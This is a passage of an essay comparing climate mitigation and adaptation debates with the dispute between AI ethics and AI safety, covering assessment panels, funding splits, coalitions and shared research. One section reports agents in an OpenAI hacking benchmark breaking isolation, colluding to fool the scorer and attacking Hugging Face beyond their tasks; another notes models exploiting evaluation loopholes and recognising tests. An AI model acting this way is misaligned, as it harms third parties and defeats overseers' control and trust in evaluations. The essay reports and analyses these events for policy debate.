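In both disputes, one side also accuses the other of being a distraction. Supporters of climate mitigation said this about adaptation, whereas in AI the accusation usually comes from AI ethics, the supposed counterpart of adaptation, and is aimed at AI safety, the supposed counterpart of mitigation. Critics of AI safety therefore sound more like Pielke and his colleagues, who defended adaptation in 2007, than like the young Al Gore, who opposed it.

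Much of the resemblance depends on timing, which is a poor guide to what AI researchers study. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that people used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead their effects lie, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, today's systems might entrench inequality or change expectations of privacy for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their work in this area, which they thought others had neglected. Such work does not obviously fit a comparison that pairs present harm with adaptation and future harm with mitigation.

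### Where that pairing breaks down

Mitigation and adaptation both respond to the same hazard, but AI ethics and AI safety often study different ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of papers from both fields and found that almost all the concern about software that manages workers, automated decisions that people cannot challenge, and data collected without consent came from AI ethics. Almost all the work on systems that improve themselves, collude with one another or hide their real reasoning came from AI safety. Removing the bias from a hiring program does nothing to stop two AI agents from colluding. Efforts to address these separate hazards compete only if they share a budget.

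AI ethics and AI safety are not completely separate, because both also study malicious use, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and systems whose workings nobody can explain. They overlap most directly on human values. About 31 per cent of the papers that tried to bridge the fields dealt with moral reasoning, as did 31 per cent of the confrontational papers and 10 per cent of those that ignored the other field. But none of the bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did.

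The pairing also breaks down because AI ethics often seeks prevention, the equivalent of leaving coal in the ground. In 2025 Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The paper concerns software that can make its own plans to suit a situation, according to All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI altogether.

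The AI ethics and AI safety camps have not become allies, even when both want to stop something. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, Hanna and Bender included its statement in an episode of their podcast, which seeks out the worst AI hype to deflate it.

The balance of power also differs. Mitigation dominated climate policy and adaptation was the newcomer, whereas in AI each side tends to see itself as the neglected one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that the expectation of superintelligence had become dominant in discussions of AI. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts the IPCC, the Paris Agreement and the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on mitigation with a handful of underfunded institutes working on loss of control over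 AI. Both complaints can be true, since one is about public debate and the other about institutions. But then neither camp can end the dispute by making room for a weaker one, as supporters of mitigation eventually did for adaptation.

The deepest difference is that the AI camps dispute whether the larger danger exists at all, whereas Gore and Pielke both accepted that emissions were warming the planet and disagreed about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already settled, and the 2 per cent reflected imperfect measurements of its path. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast,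 depends on events that are not yet settled.

The distinction doesn't justify inaction. Astronomers had good reason to keep measuring the asteroid's path, and Price's argument about low probabilities also applies to a speculative risk. But the distinction does explain why the AI quarrel is harder to settle than the one over adaptation. Part of the AI quarrel resembles the older argument over whether humans were warming the planet, a question climate scientists answered with decades of measurements. *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate practitioner's essay, acknowledges that people in AI safety are still working towards a scientific consensus and might not have time to reach one.

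Finally, adaptation had the support of a bloc of states that could refuse to sign a climate agreement. People harmed by biased software live in every country, and no group of governments negotiates on their behalf. AI ethics has had to rely on researchers, campaigners, journalists and foundations, none of whom can block a treaty.

### Controlling AI or adapting to it

The second pairing comes from within AI research. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compare their proposal to climate adaptation themselves. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from measures that reduce the harm once those two things are settled. They call the second kind adaptation. One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its secrets:

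| What the measure changes | Example | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities exist | Build models that refuse harmful requests more reliably | Control |
| Who can use them | Cut off customers who break the rules | Control |
| Whether someone misuses them | Make staff contact details harder to find | Adaptation (avoidance) |
| Whether the misuse succeeds | Teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails | Adaptation (defence) |
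| How much damage follows | Plant misleading documents among the real ones | Adaptation (remedy) |

Remedies can include compensation, so adaptation to AI covers some of what climate negotiators put under loss and damage.

Bernardi and colleagues think control will get harder as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3's training did. A government can monitor a few large companies, but monitoring every small developer would be impractical and intrusive. Anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards cheaply.

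The practitioner points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies and one or two dozen states matter most in advanced AI, at least for now. That should make it easier to begin controlling AI than it was to begin cutting emissions. But people hope that AI might cure cancer, a hope no one had for fossil fuels, and this makes restraint harder to argue for.

According to Bernardi and colleagues, work on the risks of modest AI systems already relied heavily on adaptation, while work on more advanced systems concentrated on control. If so, adaptation is neglected mainly within AI safety. They do not report how spending on AI risks is divided, so how neglected it is remains unknown.

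Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation even to loss of control. Companies, ministries and armies might gradually hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer check what it does. Regulators could restrict automation in the most important roles, require a human to approve certain decisions, and keep the power to remove an AI system that makes harmful ones. These measures would help only while people could still enforce them. If a system became strong enough to prevent its removal, adaptation would reach a hard limit in the IPCC's sense. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some damage may be irreversible and may arrive faster than institutions can prepare.

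The line between mitigation and adaptation is also less clear for AI than the line between a power station and a sea wall. The list of defences includes alignment research, which changes the AI system itself so that it acts as people wish even when they cannot supervise it.

Preparedness is also hard to measure, as governments found with the Belém indicators for climate adaptation. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) borrows from disaster research to propose ways to assess how well a society could cope with advanced AI.

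### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Bernardi and colleagues. They expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did. They want governments to build policy around resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that such limits concentrate power in a few companies, and that if many services depend on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all.

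Narayanan and Kapoor think most resilience measures would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts in government, building early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging the release of downloadable models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. The two researchers would pursue these too, but cautiously, and would change course if AI developed differently than they expect.

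Disagreement over that last group would persist even if money were unlimited. A model released to help hospitals defend themselves is also available to attackers, but restricting it may leave the hospitals exposed. Most climate adaptation does not create this kind of conflict. A sea wall, for example, does not make the sea rise. Air conditioning that runs on fossil fuels is an exception because it adds to warming.

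The writer Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. He argued that AI develops abilities even its developers did not foresee, which justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids need better defences within that time.

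That reply strongly supports investing in defences, but it also supports some control. A delay of a few months helps if defenders use the time, which is why Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing powerful models in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Control and adaptation then complement each other, just as emission cuts complement a sea wall that can hold back only one metre of water.

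*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that slowing down would be riskiest for defenders if AI is exceptionally dangerous. People can therefore agree on defences even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They add that restrictions are morally satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. They consider it an advantage that resilience costs those companies nothing. But hospitals, schools and taxpayers would have to pay for it unless governments imposed a levy on AI companies. Island states similarly complained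 about having to pay for sea walls. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could pay for resilience.

### Which pairing is closer

Climate mitigation and adaptation are closer to AI control and societal adaptation than to AI safety and AI ethics. Control and societal adaptation respond to the same hazard, and each changes how much the other is worth, as emission cuts and sea walls do. Comparing the climate dispute to the one between AI safety and AI ethics captures the resentment between two communities and their different ideas of justice, but it wrongly treats much of AI ethics as adaptation. A campaign to stop police from using face recognition is mitigation because it tries to prevent harm, and a hospital's defence against AI-assisted hackers is adaptation, whichever community proposes it.

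Climate advocates' neglect of adaptation is therefore better read as a warning to anyone who hopes to control AI at its source, including people in AI ethics, to prepare for the systems they fail to stop. It does not imply that AI safety should make room for AI ethics.

The second pairing has its own weakness, which is that there is little sign that people in AI safety ever treated adaptation as a betrayal. The practitioner only wonders whether they share the climate movement's reluctance to adapt. Like Pielke, Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation, the neglected response, without giving up the other, and they describe no hostility to it. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Nigel Lawson, who thought adaptation far more cost-effective than emission cuts, although they also believe that most attempts at control would do harm.

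### Harm that accumulates

Under one theory of AI risk, AI ethics and AI safety would be addressing the same hazard. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose definitions Narayanan and Kapoor quote, distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is an open takeover, for instance by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk is a catastrophe that builds gradually from many smaller harms caused by AI, such as serious security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions.

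Accumulative risk resembles climate change more than an AI takeover does. No single tonne of carbon dioxide causes a disaster, and the climate doesn't become dangerous at any one moment. The practitioner regrets that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The practitioner suspects that people arguing over when AGI will arrive are repeating this mistake.

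If the theory is right, some work in AI ethics also helps prevent an existential catastrophe. Fake videos that destroy trust in elections would be a present harm and a step towards a larger one. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* similarly argues that policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes.

But climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air and calculate how much warming each extra tonne causes, while AI researchers have no common unit for adding the harm from a biased hiring program to the harm from a flaw in a power grid's software. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow damage to institutions, but they blame the present course of capitalism more than they blame attackers, and they think the result is unlikely to be existential. People in AI ethics might also object that discrimination is wrong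 even if it never contributes to the end of civilisation, and that they should not have to show that it might before anyone acts on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Visible damage has sometimes pushed climate negotiations forward, as Typhoon Haiyan did shortly before governments set up the Warsaw mechanism for loss and damage. AI safety researchers, by contrast, for years had examples of worrying behaviour mostly from controlled tests. That changed in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face.

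The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills. It meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack. Early reports said that they were trying to get the answers, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

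Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their account of the scale is convincing because they had the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It does not settle how far OpenAI was to blame, since the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were outside the scope.

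Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a system willing to break rules in pursuit of a goal would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted it in critical ones. This test was a less critical setting, and the agents harmed another company from inside it. OpenAI shut down the research prototype involved, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but only after the attack.

People immediately disagreed about what the attack showed. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering would have prevented it. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she called the story of machines going rogue a distraction from OpenAI's irresponsibility.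 Both could be right, because better isolation might have kept these agents inside their test without solving the problem of building agents that don't try to get out.

Timnit Gebru and the Future of Life Institute had opposed each other over the pause letter in 2023, but after this incident both wanted OpenAI to answer for its conduct. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quoted Gebru, who accused OpenAI of turning the incident into marketing and complained that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what the company had done. Hamza Chaudhry of the institute said that if a chemical company's product ate through its container, people would demand transparency and accountability rather than marvel at the chemical.

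A coalition then asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation. The signatories listed in MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* came mostly from AI safety groups, but some came from Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, which campaign on many other issues. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* added that voluntary industry initiatives could not replace government. Nobody on the list represented AI Now or Gebru's institute, though the organisers may not have asked either group.

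The attack did more to unite people who already feared advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. The author thought it brought the companies, effective altruists and campaigners for a pause closer together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". Such a slowdown would use control to support adaptation.

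Other people dismissed the attack as a publicity stunt, or said software without intentions was nothing to worry about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, compared such arguments to climate denial. The comparison is fair to people who thought nothing serious had happened, but it would be unfair to Gebru, who thought OpenAI had underplayed the matter.

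The practitioner doubts that a shock alone is enough for rapid change, since neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 brought change in proportion to the problem. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric to argue that rapid change also needs a disruptive movement and ideas ready to use, and that AI governance has the ideas but lacks the movement. The Warsaw mechanism partly supports this argument, because vulnerable countries had been demanding help with losses for two decades before Haiyan struck.

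The negotiators in Warsaw also did not need to agree on what a typhoon was, whereas the AI camps still disagree about whether people should worry more about the agents or the company that ran them. As a result, the attack has brought the camps closer to agreement on holding OpenAI to account than on the danger of advanced AI.

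## What would reduce the conflict over AI risks

After the attack on Hugging Face, people in both AI camps wanted OpenAI to answer for its conduct, often for different reasons. Some proposals for reducing the conflict try to build on such agreements. Others would change who assesses the risks, how funders divide their money, or what the two sides call themselves. Governments have tried both joint assessment and guaranteed shares of funding in climate policy, and joint assessment has worked better.

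### One assessment for both camps

The IPCC gives governments a single body to consult about climate change. One working group assesses the physical science, another impacts and adaptation, and a third mitigation. Governments approve the summaries line by line, so a minister who later disputes a finding is disputing something their own delegation accepted.

This arrangement did little for adaptation at first, because the IPCC does no research of its own and its first two assessments had few adaptation studies to draw on. An assessment body can draw governments' attention to a neglected subject, but it can't make up for missing research.

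For some time, the closest equivalent for AI was the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in the United Kingdom. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as well as catastrophic risks. The second edition dropped the first four of these topics. In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis can help most. They left the broader concerns to other bodies.

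People from one camp did not simply push the other out. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", was a lead writer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. The second edition also covers many present harms, including fraud, faked intimate images and effects on jobs, and it has a chapter on societal resilience. But it no longer covers biased lending. The reason is respectable, since researchers understand biased lending better than they understand what future AI agents might do. Even so, governments no longer get one document from this source that sets the two kinds of risk side by side.

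The AI ethics and AI safety communities may get a shared scientific assessment from the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which now has 40 members. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, including human rights and democracy, the economy, security and child safety. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom. They emphasized different concerns in their comments at the launch, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa said the forces driving AI forward were not the ones that would deliver its benefits.

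The panel's first brief on a single subject was a harder test because it dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf had blamed bad engineering, and Helen Toner an unsolved scientific problem. The brief included both views. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Khlaaf might object to the word "graver", but she and Toner could argue more usefully about that ranking than about whether the other's explanation is a distraction.

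A panel like this can lose its authority if governments steer its findings, or if they feel the findings ignore political realities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes avoiding both as a fragile balance that the climate and biodiversity panels have shown to be possible. Speed is also a problem. The panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear, but its next annual report is due only in time for a conference in May 2027.

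Shared assessment is most useful where the camps disagree about facts, such as how likely AI agents are to escape human control. It cannot settle how much weight governments should give the worst-off people alive today compared with everyone who might die in a catastrophe.

### A guaranteed share of the money

The Green Climate Fund went further than the treaties by setting a numerical target for balancing mitigation and adaptation. In 2014 its board, which is split equally between developed and developing countries, decided to aim over time for a 50:50 split of funding between the two. It also reserved at least half of the adaptation money for especially vulnerable countries, including the poorest, small island states and African states.

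The fund measures the split in grant equivalents, which count only the part of a payment that amounts to a gift. Suppose it gives $50 million towards a sea wall and lends $150 million to a solar farm at a low interest rate. If that rate is worth $50 million to the borrower, the two projects count equally, although the solar farm received three times as much cash. The fund can therefore be closer to an equal split in grant equivalents than in total cash.

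The more serious weakness is that a rule about how the fund divides its money does not affect the total. Donors pledged the fund about $10 billion for its first four years. If they had paid in full and the fund had split the money equally, adaptation would have received $1.25 billion a year. That is less than 0.5 per cent of UNEP's lower estimate of what developing countries will need. The rule also did not bind the development banks, which supply most of the money. Vulnerable countries could use the rule to hold the fund to an equal split, but it gave donors no new reason to pay.

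A similar arrangement would be hard to apply to all AI research, because the money comes from separate foundations, companies and governments. But a public research agency with $100 million to spend on AI risks could try it. It might reserve $40 million for present harms, $40 million for catastrophic risks and $20 million for projects that address both. Researchers in each field would then know that they could not lose their grants because of a frightening headline about the other field's subject.

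The agency would soon have to decide what belongs in each category. The Green Climate Fund's board had trouble agreeing on what counts as adaptation, and an AI agency would have similar arguments about where to put research into how a model reaches its decisions. The equal shares would also be a compromise rather than an estimate of need. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy would consider $40 million wasted every year, and someone who thinks it is close would consider part of the other $40 million wasted too.

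### Renaming the sides

Several researchers have suggested dividing the two camps differently. Baum proposed in 2018 that people who care about AI's effects on society, present or future, should see themselves as one faction. Their opponents would be "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its scientific interest and regard its effects as someone else's responsibility. He rewrote Kate Crawford's complaint about distraction so that the distraction was the celebration of AI as a scientific triumph.

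Baum wanted this larger faction to change what AI researchers consider normal. He recommended starting with present harms, since researchers and officials already find those easier to take seriously. Some of the people won over would later come to care about future generations too, and researchers would still be in the habit of asking about social effects when systems that are now far off arrived. This is a sensible way to recruit people, but those in AI ethics might dislike having their subject treated as an introduction to longer-term concerns.

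Baum's proposal is also out of date because his two factions leave out people who build AI for money or strategic advantage, and much of today's dispute is about them. The executives who signed the extinction statement say they are building AI for society's benefit, which would put them in the same faction as their fiercest critics.

Prunkl and Whittlestone would drop the camps' usual labels and ask researchers to say how advanced the systems they study are, how far off the effects lie, and how certain and how extreme those effects would be. They use the 2016 exchange between Oren Etzioni and his critics to show how this might have helped. Etzioni used a survey to show that few experts expected superhuman AI soon, but Nick Bostrom's argument about existential risk, which Etzioni was attacking, did not depend on its arriving soon. The two sides actually disagreed about how important the problem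 was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

Definitions can matter a good deal when money depends on them, as Roger Pielke showed with the rule that limited climate payments to harm caused by emissions. Few AI funding rules refer to the near or long term, so clearer labels would mostly prevent misunderstandings and would not stop people from competing for the same grant.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in 2023 that the AI ethics and AI safety communities borrow methods from corporate risk management. A company lists its risks by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate each one, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The managers of a chemical plant might worry about a spill this year and about whether the business can survive in a low-carbon economy. They wouldn't call either concern a distraction, because the company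 has to plan for both.

This method cannot establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the ranking of risks can depend on that probability. Suppose biased hiring has a 90 per cent chance of doing harm worth 10, giving an expected harm of 9, and an AI catastrophe would do harm worth 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, its expected harm is 10, slightly more than that of biased hiring. If the chance is half a per cent, its expected harm is 5, and the order is reversed. The method is still useful because it shows the two sides exactly which number they disagree about. Some people in AI ethics would also refuse to score discrimination on the same scale as other harms. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that for such critics the choice of which risks to measure is already political.

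### Reporting accidents and checking systems

People who disagree about which AI risk is worse may still want the same law. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that both kinds of harm call for oversight at every stage, from design and training to changes made after release. A regulator that hires engineers to look for discrimination can also have them look for dangerous abilities.

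Incident reporting is a good example. In aviation, pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes, so investigators can find a faulty part before it kills anyone. The UN panel lists aviation, medicine and cybersecurity among the fields that AI can learn from. Under a similar system for AI, a company would have to tell a public body within days when its product caused serious harm or nearly did. That body would look for patterns, order an investigation if necessary and publish what it learned.

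For AI safety, the main gain is early warning. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators made only a short visit to OpenAI. A regulator with legal powers could have stayed longer and asked about the company's conduct too. For AI ethics, the gain is a public record that links a harm to the company that caused it. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, thought that talk of digital minds obscured this link.

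Incident reports would help AI ethics less than this suggests, because many of the harms it studies never look like incidents. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a program selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interview. About 100 more women would have been selected if the program had treated them like the men. No rejected woman can tell whether she is one of the 100, and the employer sees nothing go wrong, so nobody files a report.

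An independent audit would find the problem by comparing the two rates. But audits can miss loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A system could therefore pass an audit and misbehave later, when only an incident report would reveal it. A law that required both audits and incident reports would give each camp something it could not get from the other's preferred measure.

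Whether that happens depends on how the law defines an incident. A definition limited to events that kill dozens of people won't help someone arrested because of a faulty face-recognition match, but if every wrong answer from a chatbot counts, the regulator will receive more reports than it can handle.

Researchers have done little to work out such details together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how often papers that engage with the other field discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reporting. Among papers that try to bridge the fields, 13 of 38 from AI safety discussed oversight, but only one of 21 from AI ethics did. Seven of the 26 confrontational papers from AI ethics also discussed it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the people in AI ethics who care most about oversight are writing against AI safety rather than with it.

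Climate policy also has measures that help with both mitigation and adaptation, such as planting trees on bare hillsides. They meet little opposition, but they did not end the dispute over money, because most sea walls and power stations do not serve both purposes.

### Agreeing on the rule without the reason

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a theory of this kind of cooperation. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where Cass Sunstein had used it to explain how judges with different philosophies can reach the same verdict. Two judges can both rule for a protester without agreeing on the reason. One might think free speech helps people find the truth, while the other might think the state has no right to silence anyone.

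The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was drafted in much this way. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in discussions about it, reported that people with violently opposed beliefs could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas thought the method suited cases where a disagreement will not end soon and a practical decision cannot wait. One of their examples is disinformation. A person in AI ethics may support a bill against faked videos because the videos humiliate women and mislead voters today. A person in AI safety may support the same bill because a society that cannot agree on basic facts will handle a later crisis badly.

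They also drew on two historical examples. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, and their arguments helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a bitter public debate in 2003 left people with a crude picture of the field as two hostile sides. These examples make the idea plausible but do not prove much. The two governments that signed the 1972 treaty also wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, regardless of what the scientists said.

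Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements are fragile. Because the parties never discuss their reasons, they do not know when the agreement will stop applying. For example, two groups might support a law on testing AI models until someone proposes exempting small developers, and then discover that one group wanted every system tested while the other was concerned only with the largest few. An early compromise can also end a discussion that might have produced a better policy. Stix and Maas thought the worst outcome would be agreement on a principle too vague to change anything.

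Climate negotiators have produced several agreements of that last kind, such as the promise at Cancún to give adaptation the same priority as mitigation and the call at Belém to triple adaptation finance without stating a baseline. Each wording let governments with opposite intentions sign the same text and left the argument about money for later meetings. An agreement that leaves out the reasons needs to state even more exactly who must do what.

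### Coalitions since 2025

The fight over state AI laws in 2025 comes close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued against the ban before a House subcommittee. The Future of Life Institute, from the AI safety side of the dispute, also opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

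Each camp had something to lose from the ban. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, and legislators in California and New York were working on bills about catastrophic risk. The camps could oppose the ban without agreeing on which of these mattered most. But they can't take most of the credit for its defeat, because forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected, as had people who wanted to protect children online or stop AI from imitating musicians. The victory was also incomplete, since in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

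Passing a law requires more agreement than blocking a ban. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, which would not include a hiring program that turned away thousands of women.

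The law's sponsors were the Secure AI Project, which works on catastrophic risks; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality; and Encode, a youth organisation that doesn't clearly belong to either the AI ethics or the AI safety camp. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score defendants, a classic concern of AI ethics. Encode later sponsored this law on catastrophic risks. One organisation can therefore work on both causes, although this law dealt with only one of them.

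Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill, backed by labour unions, that would have limited how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Two explanations are possible, and neither is much comfort to people in AI ethics. The simpler one is that the workplace bill would have affected employers across the state, many of whom opposed it, while SB 53 mainly affected a few companies, one of which, Anthropic, had endorsed it. The other is that the distraction claim came true, and the governor satisfied demands for AI regulation by choosing the law about distant dangers.

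New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the extinction statement. Both state laws are better described as successes for the AI safety community, with help from some allies, than as the results of joint campaigns.

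In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised it for racing to build self-improving AI first while warning about it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical that AI will turn on humanity. Some signatories wanted AI development to go faster. This was a clear case of agreement without shared reasons, and it reached well beyond AI safety. But Tegmark and Pinker do not represent AI ethics, and it is easier to agree that a company has failed to live up to its words than to agree on what the law should require of it.

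### Research on shared problems

Cooperation might be easier to sustain in research, where people can work on the same problem without endorsing each other's priorities. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within one camp, and they propose shared research programmes and venues. They point out that the fields already study similar things under different names. AI ethics researchers ask companies to make automated decisions transparent, and AI safety researchers try to interpret what happens inside a model. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now brings people from both fields together.

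Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for specific problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers could share. The most common theme in papers that engage with the other field was that claims about safety need better evidence. It appeared in about three quarters of such papers from each side. An ethics researcher may complain that a benchmark never defines what it measures, and a safety researcher may find that a test for truthfulness actually detects the word "not". Both have the same complaint, and they could write one standard for what a test must show.

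Another shared problem is that protections can interfere with each other. Filters that reduce toxic language have made some models treat marginalised groups worse. A safety team that tested only for toxicity and an ethics team that tested only for bias would reach opposite conclusions about such a filter. If they tested it together, they could measure the trade-off between reducing toxicity and reducing bias. Climate economists did something similar when they put mitigation and adaptation into a single model, which let them estimate how much each reduces the need for the other.

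The least common theme, found in only six papers, is what happens when many AI systems interact. If most employers use hiring programs built on the same model, an applicant whom one program wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. The flaw they share could also let an attacker into all of those companies at once. Research into how much AI systems depend on shared parts would help with both problems.

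A language model produced these findings by reading 163 papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this part of its work against an independent judgement. The model also read only the few papers that already engaged with the other field or tried to combine the two sets of concerns, so the findings may make cooperation look easier than it would be for other researchers in the two fields.

### The objection to reconciliation

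Some critics do not want the conflict reduced, or at least not in these ways. They think the conflict is about who gets to decide which harms count, and that appeals for unity favour the side with more money and better access to governments. Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are not natural allies of those who work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller describe a related fear of "deferred justice", that fairness will have to wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative dangers.

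Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, take part of this seriously and warn that people can invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do. In their data, papers that engage with the other field, or try to combine the two fields' concerns, mention discrimination as a risk more often than other papers do (42 to 50 per cent, against 35 per cent). But they less often propose ways to make systems fairer (18 to 25 per cent, against 30 per cent). The individual differences are too small to rule out chance, but they fit the critics' suspicion that researchers acknowledge discrimination while doing little work on it.

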